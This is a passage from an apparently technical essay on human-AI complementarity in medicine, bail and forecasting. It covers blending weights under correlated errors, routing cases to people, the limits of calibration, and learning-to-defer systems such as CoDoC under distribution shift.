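|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 10.0 | 11.9 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the doctor's estimate a weight of −24%. Subtracting some of that estimate would cancel part of the error the doctor and the algorithm share, but it would also mean lowering a patient's score because the doctor was worried. A hospital would have to know the correlation very accurately to risk that.

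Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, explains the best weight for a doctor's estimate by whether the doctor's disagreements with the model tend to be in the right direction. If the doctor rates some patients above the model's estimate, and their risk is in fact higher than the model estimated, the doctor's estimate should get some weight, even if the doctor is less accurate overall.

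A doctor and a model using the same medical record will often make the same mistakes, and people can easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. In the example, someone who assumed their errors were uncorrelated would give the doctor 31% of the weight and expect the combined estimate's errors to have a spread of 8.3 points. If the real correlation were 0.8, the spread would be 11.0 points, which is worse than the model alone.

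Distribution shift changes the numbers that go into the formula. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and the hospital has correctly given the doctor 26% of the weight. Then, for a new group of patients, the model's errors have a spread of 20 points and the doctor's have a spread of 16. With the old weight, the blend's errors have a spread of 16.1, slightly worse than the doctor's alone. Giving the doctor 64% of the weight would reduce the spread to 13.6, but the hospital can't calculate that weight until it has outcomes for the new patients. The formula also assumes that neither estimate is biased. The Chicago models overestimated the younger generation's risk by more than half, and a blend that gave such a model most of the weight would have most of that bias.

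### Giving each case to the better judge

Now suppose that 90% of a court's cases are ordinary and 10% come from a shifted population. The figures are error rates:

| | Algorithm | Person | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Shifted cases | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| All cases | 13% | 20.5% | 11.5% |

Premises 1 to 3 hold here, and the person is clearly better on the shifted cases. Even so, perfect routing, which sends every shifted case to the person and every ordinary case to the algorithm, prevents only 15 errors per 1,000 cases compared with the algorithm alone. A real router would misdirect some cases and prevent fewer errors.

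The gain is small because shifted cases are rare. Routing helps most when neither the person nor the algorithm is clearly better overall. If shifted cases made up 40% of the total, for example, each would err on 22% of cases, and perfect routing would reduce this to 16%. If shifted cases were even more common, the gain would shrink, because the court could do nearly as well by giving every case to the person.

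Sorting cases by type also leaves most of the difference between the person's and the algorithm's errors unused. If their errors were independent within each type, both would be wrong on only 2.8% of cases. That would be the error rate of someone who could always tell which of them was right, compared with 11.5% from sorting by type.

Ferrario argues for judging teams against this stricter standard, the better of the two answers on each case. By that standard, a rule that selects one of the two answers can never achieve complementarity, since even perfect selection only equals the standard. Blending two probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome can't beat it either. If the two estimates were 60% and 80% and the patient does fall ill, any blend is further from the truth than 80%. But averaging two estimates of a quantity can beat it. If a patient will stay in hospital for six days and the two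 estimates are four and eight, their average is exactly right.

No hospital has anyone who can always identify the better answer, so a team may be well worth using even if it falls short of Ferrario's standard. The gap between 2.8% and 11.5% still measures how much could be gained by recognising errors better.

### Errors that vary from case to case

The earlier example of doctors who did worse with an algorithm than without it came from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, by Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi. They also prove when a team can succeed. The next table compares two of their invented teams. In both, the two types of patient are equally common, and the doctors give their own judgement a weight of 25% on type 1 patients and 75% on type 2. The figures are average errors.

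| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor using algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A**, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Team A, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Team A, all patients | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Team B**, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Team B, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Team B, all patients | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The two teams' doctors are equally accurate overall, and so are their two algorithms. The teams differ only in how much errors vary between the two types of patient. Errors vary more in team B, and only team B beats its algorithm.

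The general condition uses the doctor's error $h$ and the algorithm's error $a$ on each type, their overall averages $H$ and $A$, and the weight $w$ that the doctor's judgement gets on each type. When the algorithm is better on average, the team beats both if and only if

$$(H-A)\times \text{average of } w < \operatorname{Cov}(w,\; a-h)$$

The covariance on the right-hand side is large when doctors rely on themselves mainly where the algorithm does much worse than they do. The left-hand side is 0.125 for both teams. Team A's covariance of 0.10 falls short of that, and team B's covariance of 0.175 exceeds it.

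Under the assumptions Donahue and colleagues make, a team therefore cannot succeed if one party is better on every type or if the doctor's weight never changes. But a team can succeed even when both parties struggle with the same patients. In another of their examples, both have larger errors on type 1, and the team succeeds because the doctors' errors vary far more than the algorithm's. This is encouraging for tasks like reading X-rays, where a blurred image is harder for everybody.

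These results assume that the team's error on each type lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. They therefore leave out the benefit of averaging away independent noise, which is how the blend with a fixed weight of 26% could beat both the doctor and the model in the earlier example. A team with little variation between types can still gain from averaging if the doctor's and the algorithm's errors are weakly enough correlated.

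The same assumption creates a fairness problem, because any team that beats both its members must leave at least one type of patient no better off than with the doctor alone. In team B, the average error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to ethnic groups, a hospital could improve its overall accuracy by making one group's diagnoses worse.

### Using how sure each one is

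A joint rule can use confidence to choose between the human's judgment and the algorithm's in each case. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images and gave a probability for every category.

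The researchers' method treats each answer as a noisy sign of a hidden score for each category. It uses images with known answers to estimate how noisy the person's and the network's answers are, and how closely their scores rise and fall together. For a new image, it applies Bayes' rule to find the most probable category, given both answers and their confidence levels.

The correlation between a person's hidden scores and a network's was about 0.4. It was about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. For two equally able judges, the model of Steyvers and colleagues implies that a second opinion multiplies the strength of the signal, relative to the noise, by

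$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

The improvement is 20% at a correlation of 0.4 and 8% at 0.7. A person could therefore gain more from a network than from another person, even if the network is somewhat less accurate.

Pairs of one person and one network often beat both pairs of people and pairs of networks. Two people also did better than one, so a pair of people is harder to beat than a single person. But the advantage appeared only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Adding AlexNet, the weakest network, to a person didn't always help more than adding a second person. The networks were all well-known older designs, and a current model might be so much more accurate than people on this task that adding a person would no longer help.

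On the most distorted images, the combined decision was right 64% of the time when it used only the person's and the algorithm's answers, and 75% when it also used the confidence of each and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse. Asking people how sure they were helped about as much as correcting for their typical mistakes, and it is much easier for a hospital to do. It works only if people tend to be more confident when they are right, as they were here.

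### Why good calibration is not enough

Even when a doctor and a model are both well calibrated, a sensible rule for combining their judgments can do worse than either alone. Ferrario cites a "no free lunch" theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) about rules that turn calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. It proves that any such rule does worse than the less accurate of the two in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same party.

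Two imaginary clinics show why. Each has 120 patients, and the doctor and the model give exactly the same estimates in both:

| Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Patients | Ill in clinic A | Ill in clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 0 | 8 |
| 60% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 60% | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The doctor and the model are both perfectly calibrated in both clinics. Of the 100 patients the doctor gives a 10% chance of being ill, 10 are ill, and of the 20 given a 60% chance, 12 are ill. The same is true of the model. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, each makes 18 mistakes in each clinic.

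One rule is to follow whichever estimate is further from 50%. It makes 12 mistakes in clinic B but 28 in clinic A. Another is to call a patient ill if either estimate is above 50%, which makes 8 mistakes in clinic A but 24 in clinic B. Staff can't tell from the estimates alone which clinic theirs resembles. To choose a rule, they would need records of what happened to patients on whom the doctor and the model disagreed, and if conditions had changed since then, those records could lead them to choose the wrong one.

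A rule that follows the model except when a calibrated doctor gives a probability of 0% or 100% can't do worse than the model, because a calibrated doctor is always right when certain. Meehl's broken-leg example has the same structure. In practice the rule can fail, because real people are often certain and wrong.

### Cases that look the same to the model

Alur and colleagues developed a test of whether an expert can distinguish between cases that a set of models can't. In their X-ray study, eight models from a public competition all diagnosed a collapsed lung in the same 148 of 500 X-rays. Within that group, the models' answers couldn't be used to separate sick patients from healthy ones.

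The accuracy rates that Alur and colleagues report imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, making 107 correct diagnoses compared with the models' 106. Another radiologist also got 107 right, and the third got 97. Letting the radiologists overrule the models in this group would therefore have changed which mistakes were made but reduced their number little, if at all.

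The opinions are more useful for estimating risk. The chance of a collapsed lung was 72% in the whole group, 79% among patients the first radiologist thought had one, and 49% among those the radiologist cleared. A hospital could use this difference to decide which patients to re-examine first. Alur and colleagues prove that, compared with any model in the chosen set, this adjustment reduces the average squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's opinion and the outcome, minus a small allowance for how imperfectly the groups are matched.

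The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so doctors who also see the patient might add more. On the other hand, the "true" diagnosis in this study was the majority vote of five other radiologists. If radiologists tend to misread certain images in the same way, those errors would count as correct diagnoses.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to emergency departments, where doctors decide whether to admit people with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. The standard Glasgow-Blatchford Score uses nine facts about a patient to estimate how much danger they are in. The researchers first sorted 2,893 patients into groups with identical facts. Most of the 669 groups had only a handful of patients, too few to show where doctors' judgement helped.

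At most levels of the score, patients whom doctors admitted were more likely to suffer an adverse event than patients with the same score whom they sent home. The doctors evidently knew something about the patients that the score left out. But admission may also affect which events a hospital records, which could explain some of the difference.

Neither study tests what happens when conditions change. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a stable population, so it doesn't show whether the same doctors would remain informative about the same groups if that population changed.

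### When nobody knows how good the model is

Most of these methods need a record of past outcomes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder ask what a forecaster can do without one. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments in an afternoon and compare its predictions with their own. But the scientist doesn't know how closely the model's predictions match the actual results, because running the experiments is expensive.

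Byun and Wilder look for a rule that is guaranteed to improve on the forecaster's own estimates, however good or bad the AI turns out to be within the range the forecaster considers possible. Let $\delta$ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. Let $\gamma$ be the highest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, and let $n$ be the share of the variation in the forecaster's estimates that is noise. A rule that gives the AI's forecast some positive weight can guarantee a gain if and only if

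$$\gamma < \delta n$$

and the largest gain it can guarantee, in average squared error, is

$$\frac{(\delta n - \gamma)^2}{\text{variance of the AI's forecasts}}$$

Suppose 40% of the variation in the forecaster's estimates is noise, $\delta$ is 0.5, and both the truth and the AI's forecasts have a variance of 1. The error covariance then has to be below 0.2 to guarantee a gain. If it is at most 0.05, the guaranteed gain is $(0.2 - 0.05)^2 = 0.0225$, about 6% of the forecaster's squared error of 0.4.

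A high forecast from the AI could mean that the true value is high, or that the AI has made the same overestimate as the forecaster. Moving towards the AI's forecast helps in the first case and hurts in the second. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, a shared mistake is an unlikely explanation, and any AI known to be at least slightly informative can help. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI must be better, or the forecaster noisier, for the AI's forecast to help. This requirement is so strict because the forecaster is uncertain how the two sets of forecasts relate to the truth. A forecaster who knew exactly could benefit from any new information in the AI's forecasts.

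Byun and Wilder prove similar results for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. Their rule overturns the person's choice only when even a pessimistic reading of the AI's forecast supports doing so. However, all these results guarantee only that the team beats the person, which falls short of complementarity.

### How similar are people's and language models' errors?

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two collections of forecasts. The first, ForecastBench, consists of questions about the probabilities of future events. They compared 7,383 expert forecasts on 181 of these questions with forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5 and found an error correlation of 0.96. In the second collection, people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments, and the error correlation was 0.22.

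A correlation of 0.96 looks like proof that the model has nothing to add, but much of it could come from the outcomes themselves. A forecast of 60% for an event that happens is 40 points too low, and it is 60 points too high if the event doesn't happen, however good the forecast was. Every forecaster's error contains this same element of luck. If a person and a model misjudge the true probability by independent amounts, with spreads of $s_p$ and $s_m$, and the luck has variance $V$, the correlation between their total errors is

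$$\frac{V}{\sqrt{(V+s_p^2)(V+s_m^2)}}$$

For events with a true probability of 50%, $V$ is 0.25. If the person and the model each misjudge that probability by about 10 percentage points, the formula gives 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. So two forecasters could produce the figure reported for ForecastBench even if their misjudgements were unrelated. Experimental effect sizes are averages over many respondents, so chance affects them less, which may explain part of the difference between 0.96 and 0.22.

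The luck doesn't change the best weights for blending, because it affects every blend equally. Suppose the doctor's and the model's errors have spreads of 15 and 10 points and a correlation of 0.2. When those errors are measured against yes-or-no outcomes with a 50% chance of either answer, the measured correlation rises to 0.95, but the limit also rises, from 0.67 to 0.98, and the doctor's best weight is still 26%. A high correlation on yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence against combining. Byun and Wilder's condition also concerns how the forecasts move together among questions with the same true answer, which is different from the correlation between raw errors.

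Combining the experts' forecasts with the AI's hardly helped. On ForecastBench, the experts' forecasts had an average squared error of 0.154 after the researchers corrected them for systematic bias, and adding GPT-5's forecasts left the error at 0.154. On the survey experiments, adding the AI's forecasts reduced the error by about 3%.

In the ForecastBench data, though, the experts' average squared error before correction was 0.514, more than double the 0.25 that someone would score by always answering 50%. The paper doesn't explain why the error was so high. The questions may have been unusually misleading, or the outcomes may have been recorded the wrong way round. Until the cause is clear, the survey experiments are the more reliable half of the study.

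Byun and Wilder tested whether prompts could make the model's errors less like people's. Some prompts told the model to predict the human error and correct for it, others told it to reason differently from a person or from its own earlier answer, and one told it to ignore background information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset turned a positive correlation negative. In that case, the prompt asked GPT-5-mini for an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, and the correlation on the survey experiments fell from 0.22 to −0.34.

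The contrarian forecasts were less accurate than the ordinary ones, with an average squared error of 0.035 compared with 0.029. But they were more useful in combination, cutting the error of the corrected human forecasts by 6%. The gain was small because people were much better than the model at this task. On ForecastBench, telling the model to correct the human error was meant to lower the correlation but raised it to 0.995.

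### Taking a joint rule to a new topic

Byun and Wilder also tested whether a joint rule still works on a new topic. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing premise 4 under distribution shift. They fitted the best weights for the human and AI forecasts on all topics but one, then used those weights on the omitted topic. For comparison, they fitted weights on half of the omitted topic's data and tested them on the other half.

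The results varied widely by topic. Borrowed weights gave an average squared error more than six times as high as the topic's own weights on each of two topics in the survey experiments, attitudes to immigration and race and ethnicity. The error was about 50% higher for experiments on the credibility of sexual misconduct claims. Borrowed weights did worse on seven of the ten topics, in some cases only slightly. On ForecastBench, they did better than the topic's own weights on two of the four topics, perhaps because they were based on more data. Each topic included few experiments or questions, so some of this variation must be chance.

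One measure the researchers checked was not a reliable warning that the borrowed weights would do badly. The measure, which tracks how closely the human and AI forecasts match, is available before any outcomes arrive, but it changed sharply both on some topics where the weights did badly and on others where they did well. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán object that current definitions of complementarity don't specify when a team's advantage should persist after the data shift. The forecasting results suggest that this advantage may depend heavily on the topic, and that users won't easily see when it has gone.

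### Different errors on the same defendants

Criminal justice offers a direct test of whether a rule can exploit different errors. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, reanalysed Dressel and Farid's experiment. Comparing COMPAS with the combined judgement of the 20 lay people who assessed each defendant gave these results:

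| | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
| Only the people right | 15.9% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% |

For 32% of the defendants, either people or COMPAS predicted correctly whether they would reoffend, but not both. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 81% of the time, compared with about 65% for either alone. People were better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend, and COMPAS was better at identifying those who didn't.

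Tan and colleagues trained models to exploit these differences, focusing on defendants about whom COMPAS and the people disagreed. Some models predicted reoffending from both scores and the facts about the defendant, while others predicted which score to trust. The best model had an AUC of 0.60 on these defendants, compared with 0.59 for a model that used the people's score and the same facts but not COMPAS. The group had only about 340 defendants, so the margin of error was far larger than this difference.

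The researchers found little to distinguish the defendants COMPAS got right from those the people got right. COMPAS and the people both relied heavily on age and the number of previous offences, and they tended to disagree when those two facts didn't support a clear prediction. The defendants whom both misjudged had no clear distinguishing features either.

Much of the apparent room for improvement is probably luck. If a defendant has a 50% chance of reoffending, and COMPAS predicts that he will while the people predict that he won't, one of them must be right, but no rule could pick the right one better than chance. The 32% therefore overstates how much a team could gain, as would the same calculation for any outcome that is hard to predict.

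Tan and colleagues recommend collecting judges' own predictions, along with whatever else the judges knew about the case, to find out what real judges could add. Without that record, a researcher cannot tell whether a judge who was right when COMPAS was wrong had noticed something or just guessed correctly.

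## Algorithms that hand unfamiliar cases to people

Deferral, in which the system selects which cases to pass to a person, is one way to carry out the joint rule that premise 5 requires. A bail court could let a model decide the cases it predicts confidently and give the judge the rest. A component called the router would detect when the model was failing, so the judge wouldn't have to. Engineers have built routers in three main ways, each of which minimises a different quantity.

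### Abstaining when confidence is low

In the 1950s C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow's rule charges the system 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount $c$, less than 1, for abstaining. Let $h(x)$ be the model's answer, $y$ the truth, and $r(x)$ equal 1 if the system abstains and 0 if it answers. The aim is to minimise

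$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\} + r(x)\,c\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of $c$. If the model gives its most likely answer a probability of $p$, and that probability is accurate, the expected penalty for answering is $1-p$. The best policy, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, is therefore to answer only when $p$ is at least $1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, a bail model would decide the case of a defendant with an 85% chance of returning to court, but would abstain if the chance were 70%.

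The charge $c$ has to account for the person's time and any mistakes the person makes. It is the same for every case, which is unrealistic because judges and doctors find some cases much harder than others.

### Comparing the model with the person

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for handing over a case with the person's own error on that case, and called the result "learning to defer". Their example is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these patients to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Learning to defer reduces to Chow's rule when the person's expected error is the same on every case.

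Mozannar and Sontag work out the best policy when all mistakes count equally. If $m$ is the person's answer, the aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\} + r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\big]$$

and the system should defer when the person's probability of being right is at least as high as the model's:

$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_{k} P(y = k \mid x)$$

A model with 70% confidence in its prediction about a defendant should keep the case if judges are right about such defendants only 60% of the time. With 85% confidence, it should still hand the case over if judges are right about such defendants 95% of the time.

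Mozannar and Sontag train such a system by adding "defer" to its possible answers. A bail model would then answer "will return", "won't return" or "defer". Training rewards the model for answering "defer" on past cases that the person got right. The person may have used information that the model lacks, such as a conversation with the defendant, but the model has to predict from its own data when that information will help.

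Developers can also train the model and the router together, so that the model concentrates on the cases it will keep. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, used this approach to classify galaxies and detect breast cancer that had spread, with a penalty each time the system consulted a person. Teams of people and models did better than either alone. Joint training helped most when the model was too simple to learn the whole task. But a jointly trained model learns less about the cases it normally hands over, so it is a poor substitute when nobody is available to take them.

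### A separate detector

Neither rule checks whether a case resembles the training data. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* adds a detector that does this before the ordinary router runs. The detector learns a boundary around the training cases without using their outcomes. New cases that fall outside the boundary go to a person, and the router decides the rest as before.

How tightly to draw the boundary is a separate choice, which the paper makes using a small set of cases from after the shift. It describes the aim as maximising reward. Put in terms of errors, to match the other two rules, the aim is to choose the setting $s$ that minimises

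$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-D_s(x))\,L_{\text{router}}(x) + D_s(x)\,(L_{\text{person}}(x) + C)\big]$$

where $D_s(x)$ is 1 if the detector flags the case, $L_{\text{router}}$ is the loss if the ordinary router handles it, including the cost of any question it puts to a person, $L_{\text{person}}$ is the person's loss, and $C$ is the cost of the person's time.

The detector made little difference when the shift was small and a larger difference when the shift was large. In a simulation with a small shift, *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* reports a total reward of 5,253 with the detector and 5,322 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Under the largest shift, the detector raised the reward from 2,654 to 2,978.

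The largest improvement came when the researchers trained the system on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. With a small deduction for people's time, the algorithm alone scored 6,083, the ordinary router 19,912, and the system with the detector 43,066. But people alone also scored 43,066, because the detector's chosen setting sent them every case. The same thing happened on a text-labelling task with real human answers, where the system with the detector matched people alone exactly or to within a rounding error. Handing every case to people is useful when the algorithm is failing, but it doesn't show that people and the algorithm complement each other. In the digit experiment, the researchers also used simulated people who were equally accurate on both kinds of image, so they assumed premise 3 instead of testing it.

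Such a detector can only catch changes in the recorded facts, so it would miss concept shift like that in Chicago. If a court starts sending text reminders, its defendants have the same ages and criminal records as before, so the reminders would not cause the detector to flag any of them.

### How accurate the detector has to be

The earlier routing example had 10% shifted cases, and perfect routing reduced errors from 13% to 11.5%. Now suppose that a detector sends the person 60% of the shifted cases, but also 10% of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 cases:

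| | Cases | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, sent to the person | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| Shifted, kept by the algorithm | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| Ordinary, sent to the person | 90 | 20% | 18 |
| Ordinary, kept by the algorithm | 810 | 10% | 81 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 13% | 130 |

The algorithm alone also makes 130 errors. The court has given a person 150 cases to decide and gained nothing.

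Each shifted case sent to the person prevents 0.15 errors on average, and each ordinary one adds 0.10. If the detector catches a share $d$ of the shifted cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the ordinary ones, routing reduces errors only if

$$0.10 \times 0.15\,d \;>\; 0.90 \times 0.10\,f, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > 6f$$

The detection rate must therefore be more than six times the false-alarm rate. Even a detector that catches every shifted case gives no benefit if it flags more than one ordinary case in six. This is mainly because ordinary cases are so common that they make up 90 of the 150 cases the person receives.

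The required ratio changes with the share of shifted cases:

| Share of cases that are shifted | Detection rate must exceed false-alarm rate by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2% | 33 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 40% | 1 |

At 40%, any detector that does better than chance reduces errors. A court that knows a shift is under way can therefore use a much cruder detector than a court looking for rare, unusual cases. But a detector tuned for ordinary times may have the wrong settings when conditions change.

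The calculation assumes that the ordinary cases the detector flags are no harder than the rest. If the algorithm, like the person, were wrong on 20% of them, false alarms would waste the person's time but add no errors. A router that picks out difficult cases can therefore be useful even if it is poor at recognising shift.

### Confidence that comes from old data

Chow's rule and learning to defer are both optimal if the probabilities they use are correct. After a shift, those probabilities come from the wrong population. Suppose the algorithm in the example reports 90% confidence on every case but is right on only 60% of the shifted ones. With $c = 0.2$, Chow's rule never abstains. Learning to defer compares that 90% with the person's 80% accuracy on ordinary cases, so it never defers either. As a result, the person sees none of the shifted cases, despite being more accurate than the algorithm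 on all of them.

A model's confidence can even rise as cases become less familiar. Suppose the earlier formula, fitted to defendants aged 18 to 40, is a logistic regression in which each extra year of age lowers the log-odds of missing court by 0.05. If it gives a 40-year-old a 30% risk, it multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.75} \approx 0.17$ for a 75-year-old with the same record, giving a risk of 7%. The model therefore assigns a 70% probability that the first defendant will return and a 93% probability that the second will. Chow's rule would send the 40-year-old's case to the judge and leave the 75-year-old's to the model.

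A system that learns when to defer to people can do worse than the algorithm alone. In the text-labelling experiment, when researchers trained the algorithm on the smallest share of the data, the algorithm alone earned 347 after the shift, while the system that had learned when to defer earned 327.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested deferral in detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They compared two systems that had learned when to defer with five that defer whenever a measure of the model's uncertainty is too high. Most of the five run several slightly different versions of the model and measure how much their answers vary. A good deferral system should make the model more accurate on the images it does not hand to a person.

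On familiar images, both learned systems did this at low deferral rates but got worse as they deferred more. One had learned to hand over mainly images of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added noise to the images, that system consistently handed over images it would have got right and kept ones it got wrong. The uncertainty measures generally did better, but only two of the five still worked as intended on noisy images. They were also overconfident, and a tiny change in the threshold could make a system hand over every image.

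Wundram and Baumgartner then tested the models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. None of the models classified these acceptably, so the researchers did not examine which images the systems would have deferred. That leaves out the case a hospital would care about most, since a good deferral system would have passed nearly all of those photographs to a doctor. The study also had no doctors' answers, so it can't show whether deferral would have improved the final diagnoses.

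A more cautious threshold can still miss unfamiliar cases. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that accepts a prediction only if the model's output is closer to the typical output for that category than any known mistake was. But an unfamiliar case can also produce a typical-looking output, and the known mistakes won't include it.

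*Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews results on learning under arbitrary shift and concludes that any mathematical guarantee must either assume something about the structure of the change or allow the system to decline some cases. Declining cases protects the accuracy of the answers the system does give, but does not ensure that the person who receives the declined cases will judge them well.

### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

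Google researchers built CoDoC, one of the best-tested deferral systems for medicine, which works with an existing diagnostic model without retraining it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC is a form of learning to defer that uses only the diagnostic model's score, not the scan or other facts about the patient. It learns from past cases in which the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis are all known. From these it estimates whether the clinicians or the model did better at each score, and it defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they did better.

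The largest test replayed old mammograms from 25,856 British women. In the UK two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The results for one setting of CoDoC were:

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| UK double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

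CoDoC, which routes each case to either the model or human readers, did better than both with a third of the human work. The model and the readers complemented each other, but conditions were stable because CoDoC was trained on cases from the same UK screening data.

In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial models but not the two best. To test whether a better router could have helped those two, the researchers let the system learn directly from the test cases, an unfair advantage, and defer in up to ten separate score ranges. Those two models still barely improved. The radiologists may have been right where these models were wrong, but the system could not identify those cases from the models' scores.

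The researchers also applied the breast cancer model to a new group of American women, and its accuracy fell. The radiologists for this group could look at three-dimensional images as well as ordinary mammograms. CoDoC performed better than the model alone. It also detected a share of cancers 6.9 percentage points higher than a single radiologist did, without raising more false alarms, and used fewer than half as many human readings.

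This is good evidence that a team can still perform well after a change in conditions makes its algorithm less accurate. But the researchers had first retrained the router on 8,783 local cases with known diagnoses, so only the diagnostic model lacked training data from the new conditions. A hospital that replaced its scanners might wait years for such cases, since in the British data the researchers counted cancers found up to 39 months after the scan.

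Retraining a router is still much easier than retraining a diagnostic model, because the router has only one input. Dvijotham and colleagues also found that CoDoC improved on every reader in a group whose opinions were not in its training data. However, Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians had read the scans during normal work, and nobody observed how they would read a set of only those scans that were difficult for a machine.

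### When the person changes

Learning to defer also needs an estimate of how often the person is right, and that estimate can go out of date too. In a workshop study, 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. An algorithm that assumed constant accuracy would hand them too many cases in the late morning.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, built a router that uses the time a case arrives and whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it on ordinary photographs, with simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell in the same way as that of three real annotators. For the annotator who changed most, the team's accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 90.4% for a router that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual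 answers, though for one annotator the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the person's accuracy. Removing all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even then the largest reported gain was only about 0.6 points. A court can learn that its judges are usually tired by late afternoon, but it will have more trouble quickly detecting that a new law has made them less accurate.

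The router also receives the person's answers only on the cases it hands over. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has almost stopped deferring cannot detect when the person's accuracy recovers. They suggest deferring occasionally to check, which means sending some cases to the person even when the algorithm looks more accurate.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies routing when both the available experts and their reliability can change from one round to the next. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on deferring to people who were absent from the training data, and on data that change over time. Mou and colleagues changed the person but kept the task fixed, whereas the CoDoC researchers changed the patients and then retrained the router. A bail reform could change defendants' behaviour and judges' accuracy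 at the same time.

### When requests arrive together

The rules so far treat each case separately and assume that a person is always free to take it, but a shift usually affects many cases at once. In the routing example, the detector refers 150 of every 1,000 cases to a person. Suppose the court receives 1,000 cases a day and has enough staff to review 150. If a reform then raises the share of shifted cases from 10% to 50%, the same detector would refer 350 cases a day.

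If the staff could review all 350, they would reduce the day's errors from 250 to 210. If they review 150 chosen at random and the algorithm decides the rest, they prevent only about 17 errors instead of 40. They could try to review all 350 by working faster, but the benefit would disappear if hurrying raised their error rate by about 11 percentage points. The radiologists' accuracy on healthy women fell by roughly that much in a single morning.

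One response is to raise the penalty for asking a person when the queue is long. In Chow's rule this means a higher $c$, so the system abstains only when its confidence is very low. Wilder and colleagues' penalty for each question could work the same way. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* suggests using the cost of a person's time to avoid overloading the best experts. In one of its experiments, the system sent no cases to people once that cost was high enough.

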